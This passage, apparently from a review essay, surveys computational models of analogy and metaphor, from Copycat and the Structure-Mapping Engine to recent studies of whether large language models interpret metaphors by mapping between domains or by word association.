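Copycat starts with little more than the letters and their order. Small pieces of code called *codelets*, which run in a partly random order, build up a description. Some find groups and sequences, others form tentative matches between parts of the strings, and others form candidate rules. Once codelets have grouped aabbcc into three pairs, the pairs can correspond to a, b and c. In the rule "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet", "letter" then becomes "group", and the answer is aabbdd.

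Copycat can describe the same letters in different ways. In rssttt, it sometimes treats ttt as a group of three and sometimes as a group of the letter t, much as a person can think of a circus as drilled or as chaotic. It can also substitute one concept for another, which Hofstadter and Mitchell call *conceptual slippage* in *Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making*. To match abc with cba, for example, it replaces "next letter" with "previous letter". A network called the Slipnet determines which concepts can slip and how easily.

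A number called the temperature controls how random the process is. It starts high and generally falls as the program settles on an answer. If the program gets stuck, the temperature can rise again, which allows codelets to remove parts of the old description and build new ones. SME cannot revise a bad description in this way, because it works only with the descriptions it is given.

### Separate processes that take turns

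Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, agreed that the result of a comparison depends crucially on the representations, but they thought perception and mapping could still be separated. Breathing and blood circulation also depend on each other, yet it has been very useful to study them as two interacting systems.

One of their examples is a drawing of a creature whose hand has three clear prongs and a bump. People who compared it with a three-pronged creature said that both had three prongs, and people who compared it with a four-pronged one said that both had four. The comparison evidently affected what people saw, as Chalmers and colleagues would expect. Forbus and colleagues suggest that vision and comparison could produce the same effect as separate processes that alternate. Visual processing would produce a rough outline, a first comparison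 would identify the bump as a possible prong, and visual processing would then re-examine it.

PHINEAS, a program that Falkenhainer built around SME in the late 1980s, already worked in this way. In one test, it had to explain the temperature changes when a hot brick goes into cold water, but it had no theory of heat:

1. It searched its stored examples and found one in which a flow of liquid evened out two pressures.
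2. SME matched the changes in temperature with the changes in pressure, and projected a new process that resembled the flow of liquid.
3. The program then had to find something that could serve as the pipe. It knew that a pipe is a kind of connection and that an object immersed in water touches the water, so contact could play that role.
4. It simulated the new theory to check whether it would produce the observed temperatures.

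Forbus and colleagues also pointed out that Copycat relies on hand-written knowledge. Its designers chose its 24 kinds of codelet, the 41 slippages it allows, and the numbers that determine how easily each concept slips. Burns (1995) mentions the same potential criticism of codelets in a review of Hofstadter's book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*. Copycat's descriptions were also smaller, with 15 relations between the letters and groups in a typical puzzle, compared with 88 relations in the heat example in PHINEAS.

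A puzzle from the 1998 paper shows how this affects comparisons between unlike things. If abc changes to abd, does "Mercury, Venus, Earth" change to "Mercury, Venus, Mars" or to "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter"? SME could answer Mars if it had descriptions of the order of the alphabet and of the planets' distances from the sun. Copycat could do so only if someone had already linked the two kinds of order in the Slipnet, no matter how much information it had about each subject.

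The circus sentence supports what Chalmers and colleagues said about SME, but Copycat would do no better with it. Someone would have to write codelets for circuses and campaigns and decide in advance which concepts could slip into which, and those choices would again settle much of the answer. A cycle like the one in PHINEAS seems more promising. A program could start with the drilled crew, find that a well-organised campaign doesn't fit the conversation, retrieve other facts about circuses and compare again. Building the representation and mapping it would then affect each other but remain separate processes. Checking the result would be difficult, however. PHINEAS could test its theory against the observed temperatures, but testing a reading of the circus sentence would require knowing that the speaker was complaining.

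Morrison and Dietrich (1995), in *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*, thought the two sides were arguing about different things. SME models how people understand an analogy they are given, while high-level perception is about how people construct representations and come up with new analogies. Morrison and Dietrich concluded that hand-written descriptions may be legitimate in a model of understanding. This defence is weaker for metaphor, because a person who hears the circus sentence is given a source and a target but still has to decide which facts about circuses to consider.

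In a 2017 paper, Forbus, Gentner and two colleagues conceded much of the original complaint. They call *tailorability* the most serious concern about hand-written examples. Modellers can choose a representation that produces the result they want, often without realising it. They say the best remedy is to use descriptions that another program or organisation has produced independently.

### Relations that mean the same but have different names

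Even a well-chosen description can fail because of the names it uses. Suppose one person writes Dazzles(acrobats, crowd) and another writes Enthuses(candidates, voters). The two verbs have similar meanings, but a program that requires identical names will not match them.

Dropping the requirement that matched relations have the same name would allow matches that are too loose. IAM, a rival program, can match statements that share only their form, so it can treat "Fido eats Kibbles" as analogous to "John loves New York". SME uses a compromise called *tiered identicality*. It keeps the requirement by default, but lets different dimensions, such as pressure and temperature, match if they occupy the same place in a larger matching structure. Two different relations can match only if that would noticeably improve the mapping and there is a principled reason to pair them.

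PHINEAS used a hierarchy of concepts to justify matching different relations. Two relations could match if they had a close common ancestor, so Dazzles and Enthuses could match if the hierarchy listed both as ways of exciting people. The ancestor has to be close because, at the top of the hierarchy, both are just ways of affecting someone, and so are boring people and arresting them. A program that accepted such general ancestors would find matches everywhere and could conclude very little from them.

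Forbus and colleagues preferred another solution, *re-representation*, which breaks a relation into parts. They give the example of louder(Fred, Gina) and bigger(Bruno, Peewee), which do not match. Rewritten, they do:

- greater(loudness(Fred), loudness(Gina))
- greater(size(Bruno), size(Peewee))

The program can now match loudness with size. If someone adds that Gina could use a megaphone, the mapping helps make sense of stilts for Peewee, because the megaphone would make up for a lack of loudness and the stilts for a lack of size.

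Children may learn to do something similar. Kotovsky and Gentner asked four-year-olds whether black-grey-black went with big-little-big or with big-big-little. At first the children did no better than chance, but they could see the match after intensive practice with each dimension separately, or after learning a word for the pattern, such as "symmetry". Forbus and colleagues speculate that young children describe each kind of experience in its own way, and that language gradually gives them a common vocabulary. A program needs a common vocabulary too, and if its knowledge is written by hand, somebody has to design that vocabulary.

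### Facts, stereotypes and Cyc

Cyc is the largest attempt to give a machine everyday knowledge by hand. People have been adding statements to it for four decades, including many too obvious to mention, such as that citizens of the same country have the same head of state but different heads on their bodies. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cyc has more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs. Running so many takes considerable computing power, and further programs have to decide which ones to use. Outsiders can't easily judge how much Cyc covers because its knowledge base is proprietary.

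More facts about circuses would not necessarily help SME interpret the usual political metaphor, which relies on a stereotype of circuses as disorderly. An accurate description of how circuses operate would probably include the rehearsals, the timetable and the safety checks, making SME more likely to conclude that the campaign is well organised. The knowledge base would also need to record what people associate with circuses, true or not, and mark those associations as the kind speakers use in metaphors.

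Researchers have often dealt with the knowledge problem by limiting the subject. Forbus and colleagues (2017) describe a project that tested Companion, a larger system that relies on SME, on part of a high-school physics exam. The Educational Testing Service, which runs the exam, wrote the problems and worked solutions as formal statements in Cyc's vocabulary. Its staff did not know how Companion solved problems, so they could not have tailored the descriptions to it. Companion could solve equations but started with no physics equations, which it learned from the worked solutions. It could then solve new problems with different numbers, different everyday objects or irrelevant extra events. Physics has an agreed vocabulary and definite answers, which makes writing down the necessary knowledge much easier than collecting everything a speaker might mean by "circus".

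### The cost of matching

A larger knowledge base also gives the program more to compare. A structured description is a network, or graph, of statements and the things they are about. Finding the best match between two graphs is *NP-complete*, which means that no known method is both fast and certain to find the best answer in every case. In general, the work grows exponentially with the size of the descriptions.

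SME's slowest step is merging the kernels, the clusters of compatible matches. The original version tried every consistent combination, so in the worst case the work grew with the factorial of the number of kernels, which is 120 for five kernels and more than a trillion for 15. The current version uses a *greedy* method, which builds on the highest-scoring kernel and never revises a choice. The whole program now runs in time proportional to at most n² log n, where n is the number of items in each description, so doubling the size of the descriptions can slightly more than quadruple the work.

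A greedy method can miss the best answer. Suppose three kernels score 10, 9 and 9, and the two 9s are compatible with each other but not with the 10. SME starts with the 10 and can add nothing to it, although the two 9s together would score 18. To reduce this problem, SME starts again from the best kernel it has not yet used, and it can return up to three mappings. In this case, its second attempt would find the mapping that scores 18.

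In a test on 56 analogies, an early greedy version found the same best mapping as the exhaustive search in 52 cases, or 93%. Grootswagers wrote his own greedy version, which got the best score for 87.5% of artificially generated pairs and 99.89% of pairs of plays. The four failures in the first test involved many large, mutually incompatible kernels. A rich description of a circus might cause the same problem, but this problem seems unlikely to be the main obstacle to understanding metaphors.

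In practice, SME also does far less work than in the worst case. On the physics problems, it considered on average only 2% of the possible local matches, partly because most statements have different names and so never match. Looser rules about names would therefore make the search slower as well as less selective.

### Programs that produce the descriptions

In most of the recent work with SME, another program generates the descriptions. For example, the drawing program CogSketch generated descriptions for a test in which people pick the odd one out of six images. The model solved 39 of 45 problems, and those it missed were among the hardest for people. CogSketch's designers had still decided which spatial relations it could record.

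Language is harder to convert into formal statements. A program called MoralDM used SME to compare moral dilemmas. In one, a dam will wipe out 20 species of fish unless someone opens it, which would wipe out two other species. People had to rewrite the stories in simplified English before a language program converted them into formal statements. Gentner and Forbus cite work on learning by reading in which Nakos and Forbus (2023) added language models to Companion.

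Sultan and Shahaf (2022), in *Life is a Circus and We are the Clowns*, start from ordinary paragraphs. One of their examples compares an animal cell with a factory:

1. A neural network turns each sentence into questions and answers. "What provides something?" has the answer "the mitochondria" in one text and "the electrical generators" in the other.
2. The program groups different names for the same thing, such as "the animal cell" and "animal cells".
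3. Another neural network turns the questions into vectors. The more similar the questions that two things answer, the more similar their roles.
4. A search finds the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest total similarity.

The program correctly paired the mitochondria with the generators and the cell's outer membrane with the security guards. It failed to pair the ribosomes with the machines or the cell's internal channels with the hallways. Sultan and Shahaf note that the program can't detect a relation described across two sentences, as when one sentence says that cells produce proteins and the next says that ribosomes are used for this.

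They then searched for analogies among 390 paragraphs about processes, which make about 76,000 pairs. About 3% of all the pairs were analogous, compared with 79% of those at the top of the program's ranking. Some of these analogies were easy to find because they were between closely related subjects, such as how rain and snow form. The more distant matches, such as between digestion and the weathering of rocks, are closer to what a metaphor requires. In a separate check, the program found the correct mappings 87% of the time.

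The program discards "why" questions, so it loses many of the causes that systematicity depends on. It also produces a mapping without candidate inferences. Given one paragraph about a circus and another about a campaign, it could pair the performers with the candidates but would not infer that the candidates' stunts distract the voters. Someone would also still have to choose the paragraph about the circus, and a safety manual would describe a circus very differently from a newspaper column.

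Tudor and colleagues describe a chatbot, built in 2024, in which a language model writes some of the knowledge. The model translates what the user types into formal statements, and a symbolic reasoner called s(CASP) works out what follows from them. Under one rule, two films are related if the same person acts in both, so the chatbot can move from *Titanic* to *Catch Me If You Can*, which both star Leonardo DiCaprio. The language model also helps to write new rules, including one that links *Titanic* to a Batman film because in both the "hero sacrifices himself for others".

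The Batman rule is much closer to a metaphor than the DiCaprio rule, but the language model did the interesting part, which was finding what the two films have in common. It wrote that down as a rule, and s(CASP) only had to apply it. A programmer can trace the chatbot's suggestion to that rule but can't trace how the model arrived at the rule.

| System | What produces the description | What remains symbolic |
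|---|---|---|
| SME with CogSketch | A drawing program, sometimes with help from neural networks for vision | The spatial statements, the matching and the inferences |
| MoralDM | People who simplify the text, then a language program | The statements, the comparison of stories and the rules for choosing |
| Companion, in Nakos and Forbus's work | A symbolic language system working with language models | The language system, and the comparisons that use SME |
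| Sultan and Shahaf's program | Neural networks that read ordinary paragraphs | The one-to-one rule and the search for a mapping; neural vectors measure similarity |
| The s(CASP) chatbot | A language model that writes statements and some rules | The reasoning from those statements and rules |

A language model could also write the circus description for SME. If it first read the conversation, it could leave out the crew when the speaker was complaining and include it when the speaker was praising the campaign's discipline. This would give SME the sensitivity to context that Chalmers and colleagues found missing, but the language model would be doing most of the selecting. To measure what SME contributes, researchers could have the model describe circuses and campaigns without seeing the metaphor, then check whether SME still found the right inferences.

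## Whether language models map between domains or lean on word associations

When a language model reads "The campaign is a circus" and answers that the campaign is chaotic, it may have mapped the circus onto the campaign, or it may just have associated the words "circus" and "chaos". To tell the two apart, researchers change something that should affect the answer under only one explanation.

### What each explanation predicts

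| Change to the test | If the model maps between domains | If the model leans on word associations |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the metaphor: "The candidates have pitched a big top and climbed in" | The interpretation stays the same | The interpretation gets worse, because the usual words are missing |
| Use a less familiar source with a similar structure: "The campaign is a talent show with every act on at once" | A little harder, but usually right | Much harder |
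| Reverse the sentence: "The circus is a campaign" | The interpretation changes | The interpretation stays much the same |
| List the answer options in a different order | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same, so any change points to some other shortcut |

Mapping and word association are harder to separate than the table suggests. Familiarity helps people too, and students often restored the normal order of the reversed Serbian metaphors. A drop in a model's score therefore means little without people's scores on the same items. Any mapping a language model computes must also start from associations, because the model learned from how words occur together. Mapping also requires keeping track of roles, so that the candidates correspond to the performers and not to the crowd.

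### Rewriting the metaphors literally

If metaphors make a test hard, a model should do better when they are rewritten in literal language. Sanchez-Bayona tested this with seven open models from 2023 to 2025 and five collections of sentence pairs. The models had to judge whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first. Command R+, a 2024 model from the company Cohere, then rewrote the metaphorical sentences literally, and the models judged the pairs again.

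Qwen2.5 72B (2024), the best of the seven, did worse on the literal version of every collection. The table also gives the average number of characters that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one sentence of a pair into the other. A low number means the two sentences share most of their wording.

| Collection | Correct, metaphorical | Correct, literal | Characters to change, metaphorical | Characters to change, literal |
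|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.43% | 88.58% | 6 | 24 |
| IMPLI | 95.04% | 87.57% | 12 | 35 |
| FLUTE | 87.50% | 86.69% | 24 | 37 |
| Fig-QA | 85.24% | 80.57% | 27 | 36 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.47% | 88.63% | 101 | 108 |

The paper gives Qwen's averages as 92.11% for metaphors and 85.85% for literal paraphrases, which exaggerates the gap. The first figure matches the scores in the table only if Fig-QA is left out, and the second only if Meta4XNLI is left out. Across all five collections, the averages are 90.74% and 86.41%, a drop of about four points instead of six.

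Sanchez-Bayona attributes the drop to the wording of the pairs. Many of the original pairs differ by a single word, as in "Came the Spring with all its blunder" and "Came the Spring with all its splendor". A model can detect the clash between "blunder" and "splendor" without interpreting anything. When Command R+ paraphrased the second line as "The season of Spring arrived with its full beauty", Qwen got the pair wrong. Qwen also scored highest on Figurative-NLI and IMPLI, the two collections whose pairs share the most wording.

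Meta4XNLI doesn't fit this explanation. Its sentences are about twice as long as those in the other collections and its pairs share the least wording, yet Qwen did better on it than on Fig-QA or FLUTE. Part of the problem is the measure of shared wording, since longer sentences have more characters to change. With only five collections, it is also hard to separate the effect of wording from the effects of their other differences.

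On Fig-QA, all four smaller models did better with the literal versions. Llama 3 8B (2024) rose from 76.17% to 81.58%, and Gemma 3 4B (2025) from 70.93% to 78.20%. The three larger models all did worse with them. Metaphor seems to have been an obstacle for the small models that the larger ones had mostly overcome.

The paraphrases are the weakest part of the study. In one original pair, the first sentence said that a woman was Chanel's muse for seven years, and the second said that she was Chanel's muse. Command R+ changed the first sentence to say that she worked as a model. Qwen sensibly answered that a model need not be a muse, but was marked wrong because the answer key hadn't changed. In another pair, Command R+ replaced "Her mind is a steel trap" with "Her mind is very sharp", which is still a metaphor. Qwen got 375 of the 4,315 pairs right in their original form and wrong after the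 rewriting. Sanchez-Bayona examined some of these errors by hand but not the whole set of paraphrases, so nobody knows how many of them came from Command R+'s mistakes.

The study makes a good case that tests built by swapping one word are too easy, but it doesn't establish that the models can't interpret metaphors. Sanchez-Bayona attributes the models' success to surface features, examples in the prompt and "linguistic knowledge". Linguistic knowledge, though, could include whatever a reader needs to interpret a metaphor.

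### Interpretations that drift from the intended feature

In *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at what models get wrong when they interpret a metaphor. They tested GPT-4 from 2023; GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B from 2024; and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 from 2025.

One of their tests was a multiple-choice version of Fig-QA. For "This blanket is as insulating as a wet tissue", the options were:

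- The blanket does not keep me warm.
- The blanket keeps me very warm.
- The blanket keeps me really cozy.
- The blanket makes me feel quite warm.

All seven models scored between 46% and 52%, whereas guessing among the four options would give 25%. Ye and colleagues call these scores near chance, but that would be true only for a model that grouped the options into their two meanings and then picked between those at random.

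GPT-4 had scored over 90% on Fig-QA when it chose between two opposite paraphrases, and it is hard to see why adding two more versions of the wrong answer would lower its score to 50.77%. It is also odd that a small model such as Llama 3.1 8B came within six points of the best model. A fault in the test could produce this pattern. For example, if the answer key was correct for only one of the two opposite metaphors in each Fig-QA pair, a perfect reader would score 50%. There is no direct evidence of such a fault, but the results are too odd to support a conclusion about metaphor.

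Ye and colleagues didn't put much weight on multiple choice either. Their main method measures how far a model's own interpretation strays from the intended feature. They used an OpenAI model to turn each sentence into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. Three embeddings then define a flat plane: a human interpretation of the metaphor, R, a human interpretation of its opposite, R′, and a literal paraphrase written by a model, S. The distance of the model's interpretation, M, from this plane is

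d = ‖(M − R) − P(M − R)‖

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the plane. If M lies on the plane, d is zero.

The examples show what the measure can detect. "The monks had the honor of a lawyer" is meant to convey that the monks were not honourable. One interpretation, that they "had the privilege of legal representation", is 0.79 from the plane. It is a plain failure of selection because it carries over the lawyer's job and leaves out the lawyer's reputation. For "The monks had the honor of a knight", the interpretation "had a prestigious recognition" is only 0.12 from the plane.

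But the plane also passes through the opposite interpretation. An interpretation that the monks with a lawyer's honour were very honourable would have a distance of exactly zero, even though it reverses the metaphor's meaning. The measure shows whether an interpretation is about the right quality but doesn't distinguish having that quality from lacking it. The distances also depend on the model that produced the embeddings, so GPT-4o's average of 0.18 and Llama's 0.29 show only that Llama's interpretations were further from the plane.

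To check the measure, a master's student rated 50 of o3-mini's interpretations from 0 to 2. The 25 closest to the plane averaged 1.96, and the 25 furthest from it averaged 0.84. The measure is therefore related to correctness, although the student considered seven of the furthest interpretations fully correct. Because all 50 came from the extremes, the check doesn't show how well the measure works in the middle of the range, where most interpretations lie.

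### Words that stay the same in every context

Ye and colleagues also tested whether models use the sentence around a metaphor. They took about 2,900 sentences with one metaphorical word each, such as "The council appealed by case stated". A model listed 20 literal substitutes for "appealed" after seeing the whole sentence, and 20 after seeing the word alone. If the two lists had any word in common, the model scored 1, the maximum. Otherwise, its score was the similarity of the closest pair of words. In a second version, models listed metaphorical substitutes for literal words.

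Average scores ranged from 73% to 82% for literal substitutes and from 65% to 79% for metaphorical ones. Even among the relatively novel metaphors, DeepSeek-R1 got the full score on more than half.

This is weaker evidence for fixed associations than it looks, because the scoring is very generous. One shared word out of 20 is enough for full marks, so a model could change the other 19 to suit the sentence and still appear to ignore it. Shared words are also often correct, as "petitioned" is a reasonable substitute for "appealed" with or without the council. Ye and colleagues accept that the overlap doesn't show the models disregarded context.

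A sharper test would use source words whose metaphorical meaning depends on the target. "Snowflake" should produce "unique" when the target is a child and "short-lived" when it is youth. A model that gave the same list of properties for both would be relying on the word "snowflake" alone. Calling a campaign a circus is a weaker test, because a model would produce "chaos" whether it mapped between the domains or only associated words.

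In a third experiment, most models were better at detecting metaphors when Ye and colleagues replaced the metaphorical word with a related word that didn't fit the grammar, as in "The council complainant by case stated". DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 28.68% to 46.41%. The models may have been treating oddness as a sign of metaphor, much as Wilks's program did when a sentence violated a verb's preferences. However, fewer than half of the original sentences had a suitable replacement word, so the two scores come from different sets of sentences.

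### Judging whether a metaphor is familiar and whether it is apt

A model that relies on word associations should be better at rating how familiar a metaphor is than how apt it is. Pissani, Jobanputra and Demberg (2026), in *LLMs replicate metaphor norms based on word co-occurrence*, asked eight open models to rate 300 two-word metaphors for both qualities, from everyday ones such as "broken heart" to poetic ones such as "unkempt afternoon". They compared the answers with ratings from an earlier study of 164 native English speakers. Familiarity meant how often the rater had come across the expression. To rate the aptness of "butter fingers", for instance, people judged how well butter conveys slipperiness.

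These are the correlations with people's ratings when the metaphors appeared in a sentence:

| Model | Familiarity | Aptness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (2025) | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B (2025) | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Apriel 1.5 15B (2025) | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (2025) | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B (2025) | 0.65 | 0.24 |
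| Apertus 70B (2025) | 0.58 | 0.29 |

Every model matched people's familiarity ratings much better than their aptness ratings. The aptness ratings were less consistent, with a reliability of 0.78 against 0.88 for familiarity, but that explains only a little of the difference. A perfect model's correlation with noisy ratings can't be much higher than the square root of their reliability, which is 0.88 for aptness and 0.94 for familiarity. Dividing the best scores by these limits gives 0.52 for aptness and 0.82 for familiarity.

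Pissani and colleagues conclude that models do well when word co-occurrence is enough and struggle when they have to relate the source to the target. Their own figures point to two problems with this conclusion.

People's familiarity and aptness ratings were closely related, with a correlation of 0.75, so a model that couldn't judge aptness could still have done fairly well by repeating its familiarity ratings. Qwen3-Next's familiarity ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's. Repeating them as aptness ratings would have given a correlation of roughly 0.57 (0.76 × 0.75) with people's aptness ratings, assuming that familiarity was the only link between the two. Its actual score was 0.46, so Qwen3-Next wasn't simply reporting how common an expression was when it rated aptness.

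Pissani and colleagues also asked whether the metaphorical word was the first, as in "brilliant student", the second, as in "early bird", or both. They class this task as one that requires relating source to target. Five of the eight models had correlations between 0.69 and 0.81 with people's ratings, as high as their correlations for familiarity. Mistral Small and Apertus had correlations close to zero, so the difficulty seems specific to certain models.

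Pissani and colleagues did not measure co-occurrence in the models' training data either, but they compared the familiarity ratings with how often each expression appears in a large collection of American English. The correlation was 0.43 for people and between 0.30 and 0.47 for the models, so the models' ratings did not follow frequency much more closely than people's did.

The low aptness scores are still the best evidence here that models are missing something about the relation between source and target. But rating a metaphor is a different task from understanding one, since a person can know exactly what "cold feet" means without having a firm opinion on how well coldness conveys it.

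### Metaphors as analogy questions

Analogy questions come closer to testing a mapping, because the right answer depends on a relation. Boisson, Ushio and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Are Metaphors Processed by Language Models?* that a metaphor usually implies an analogy. For example, "His editing style was a chainsaw" suggests that the style was to the text what a chainsaw is to a forest.

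They began with perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a piece of text. For a sentence of m tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/m) · Σ log P(token | the tokens before it)]

so the more probable the tokens, the lower the perplexity. Most models found "Failures are bruises" less expected than the literal "These marks are bruises". Metaphors in general fell somewhere between literal sentences and nonsense such as "Bottles are bruises". Unexpected text isn't necessarily text that a model can't interpret, though. When Boisson and colleagues asked GPT-4 (2023) to sort such sentences into literal, metaphorical and nonsensical, it got 91.4% right. It got 78.6% right when the items were full analogies, such as "Answer is to riddle what key is to lock".

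Boisson and colleagues then used 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In one, the test-taker must find the pair related in the same way as "weave" and "fabric" from "illustrate" and "manual", "hang" and "picture", "sew" and "thread", "bake" and "oven", and "write" and "text". The answer is "write" and "text", since weaving produces fabric and writing produces text. A model that chose by association might pick "sew" and "thread". They labelled 103 of the correct analogies as metaphorical, including this one, because people speak of weaving a story, and 239 as non-metaphorical.

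| Model | Metaphorical analogies | Other analogies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 75.0% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 62.5% | 55.8% |
| Mixtral 8×22B (2024) | 55.7% | 50.5% |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 49.5% | 41.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 32.6% | 28.5% |

Guessing would score 20%. All five models did slightly better on the metaphorical analogies, although the difference was not statistically reliable for either GPT model. If language models were especially weak at mapping between distant domains, they should have done worse on these questions.

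Boisson and colleagues suggest that the metaphorical pairs may also appear together more often in ordinary writing, which would give models an advantage through association. When they ignored the models' written answers and instead took the option with the lowest perplexity, the advantage mostly disappeared, and smaller models did worse on the metaphors. Analyzing the wrong answers would help show whether models rely on association, since a model that does should often choose "sew" and "thread".

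### Shuffled alphabets and reordered answers

The longest argument about mapping and association concerns puzzles with hardly any words. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy, including the letter puzzles Hofstadter designed for Copycat, such as "If abcd changes to abce, what does ijkl change to?"

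Lewis and Mitchell (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, suspected that GPT-3 had benefited from similar material in its training data. They gave people and models the same puzzles with invented alphabets. In one, b and u were swapped, so it began a, u, c, d. In others, up to 20 letters were out of place, or symbols replaced the letters entirely. The relation to find was the same as before, and the prompt included the whole invented alphabet.

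Lewis and Mitchell made similar changes to a number puzzle in which the solver fills a gap in a three-by-three grid. In one variant they moved the gap from its usual place at the bottom right, and in another they replaced the digits with symbols.

| Puzzle | People | GPT-3 (2022) | GPT-3.5 (2023) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest letter puzzles, average over all alphabets | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
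| Letter puzzles with three added complications | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |
| Number grid, original | 71.5% | Not tested | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Number grid, gap moved | 77.1% | Not tested | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| Number grid, symbols for digits | 70.4% | Not tested | 79.0% | 79.2% |

On the simplest letter puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got much worse as the alphabet became stranger. Moving the gap in the number grid lowered GPT-4's score by more than 30 points, although it could locate the gap. The model may have relied on the gap coming last, where the answer continues the text. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference, which is some evidence against the view that the models only recognise familiar material.

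The story puzzles are the most relevant to metaphor. In one, a mule thinks some pears are rotten and wants to check, but can't reach them and is disappointed. The solver has to choose between two stories about a girl in a record shop. In the correct one, she suspects the records are bad and wants to find out, but can't afford them and is disappointed. In the other, she wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides they are probably boring. Because the two stories have much the same events with different causes, choosing correctly requires a preference for shared causes like the one Clement and Gentner found in students.

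Lewis and Mitchell noticed in the original data that GPT-4 got 16 of 18 such puzzles right when the correct story came first, but only 11 when it came second. In their own tests, they confirmed this order effect in GPT-4 and found none in people. They also noticed that the correct story often follows the source sentence by sentence, which a solver could exploit without considering causes. Rewording the correct story seemed to lower GPT-4's performance more than people's, though they state this less firmly.

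Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) defended their original findings in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that an invented alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models are known to count badly. They gave the puzzles to a January 2024 version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to look up the letters' positions and did about as well as people. Without code, it did significantly worse. 46% of its mistakes followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes.

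This is a good reply, but the experiment changed more than the ability to count. The prompt without code told GPT-4 to give only the answer, whereas with code GPT-4 could reason at length before it answered, and usually did. The extra reasoning could account for some or all of the improvement. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could generally name the next letter in an invented alphabet, though a model might still lose its place when a puzzle requires several such steps.

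*Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) compared models with children and adults on puzzles that used the Latin alphabet, then the Greek alphabet, then a list of symbols. Children and adults easily transferred what they had learned to the unfamiliar lists, but the models did not. Webb and colleagues' point about counting may apply to these lists too, but if counting is the obstacle, the children overcame it without code to help them.

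The dispute bears on metaphor only indirectly, because researchers chose letters and symbols that carry hardly any associations, while the words in a metaphor carry many. A model might fail to find the next symbol in a made-up list and still match candidates with performers, who appear often in its training text. The puzzles do show that the models understood relations less generally than people do, which matters most for metaphors unlike any in the training text.

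### What happens inside a model when an analogy fails

*The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined the vectors inside models as they worked on four-term analogies and stories, rather than inferring the process from their answers. When a model solved a four-term analogy, information about both the attributes of things and the relations between them passed through its middle and upper layers. When it failed, information about relations was often missing from those layers.

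In other failures, the model had found the relation but did not apply it to the new pair. The equivalent for the circus sentence would be representing that performers compete for the crowd's attention but concluding nothing about candidates and voters. Lee and colleagues say that people don't usually have this second difficulty. The researchers could partly repair the model's failure by copying a vector from one point in the calculation to another, much as Li and colleagues did with metaphors. Copying the vector changed the outcome, so it evidently contained the relation in a form the model could use.

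Success with stories was associated with strong structural alignment, meaning that the model's internal representations of corresponding parts matched. When the model failed, the alignment was weak or connected the wrong parts.

These findings fit neither explanation in its simple form. A model that only associated words would not need to represent a relation separately from the things it connects, or to line up two stories part by part. But the process is fragile, and a model may have everything it needs for a mapping and still fail to complete it. Lee and colleagues studied analogies that state both sides in full. A metaphor leaves most of the source unstated, so the experiment would be worth repeating with sentences like "The campaign is a circus", where the model also has to select which relations to consider.

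### Scoring language models against the theories

Donvito and Lieto scored language models on the same six requirements that they applied to SME and METCL, to assess how far the models follow the psychological theories. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o together scored 0.1 out of 1, compared with 0.6 for SME. They met only one requirement, projecting new inferences.

| Requirement | Weight | SME | GPT models | What Donvito and Lieto say about the GPT models |
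|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one correspondence | 0.1 | Yes | No | Distracting options lead them to wrong matches |
| Parallel connectivity | 0.1 | Yes | No | Their answers change when the wording does |
| Systematicity | 0.3 | Yes | No | The evidence doesn't allow a definite answer |
| Projecting inferences | 0.1 | Yes | Yes | They behave as if they do it |
| Forming a category | 0.3 | No | No | An open question |
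| Selecting properties | 0.1 | No | No | An open question |

Three of the GPT models' five failures are actually unknowns, and these three carry 0.7 of the total weight. The models would score 0.8, higher than SME, if they met all three requirements, and would stay at 0.1 if they met none. Donvito and Lieto found that their ranking held when they changed the weights by 30%, but they didn't test what would happen if the uncertain marks were wrong.

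They also apply two standards. They accept that language models don't project inferences in the way structure-mapping theory describes, but give them the mark for inference projection because the results are equivalent. They mention that GPT-3 appeared to prefer deeper relational structure in stories, as people do, but withhold the mark for systematicity because other researchers have criticised that work. To be consistent, they would have to judge both criteria by behaviour or both by mechanism.

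In a 2023 study by Stevenson and others, language models solved analogies such as "body is to feet as table is to what?" about as well as children aged 7 to 12. But the models' success depended largely on how closely the answer was associated with the third word, here "table", and much less on the relation between the first two. This is the clearest sign in this research that models rely on association, because a model can produce the right answer, "legs", from its association with "table" alone.

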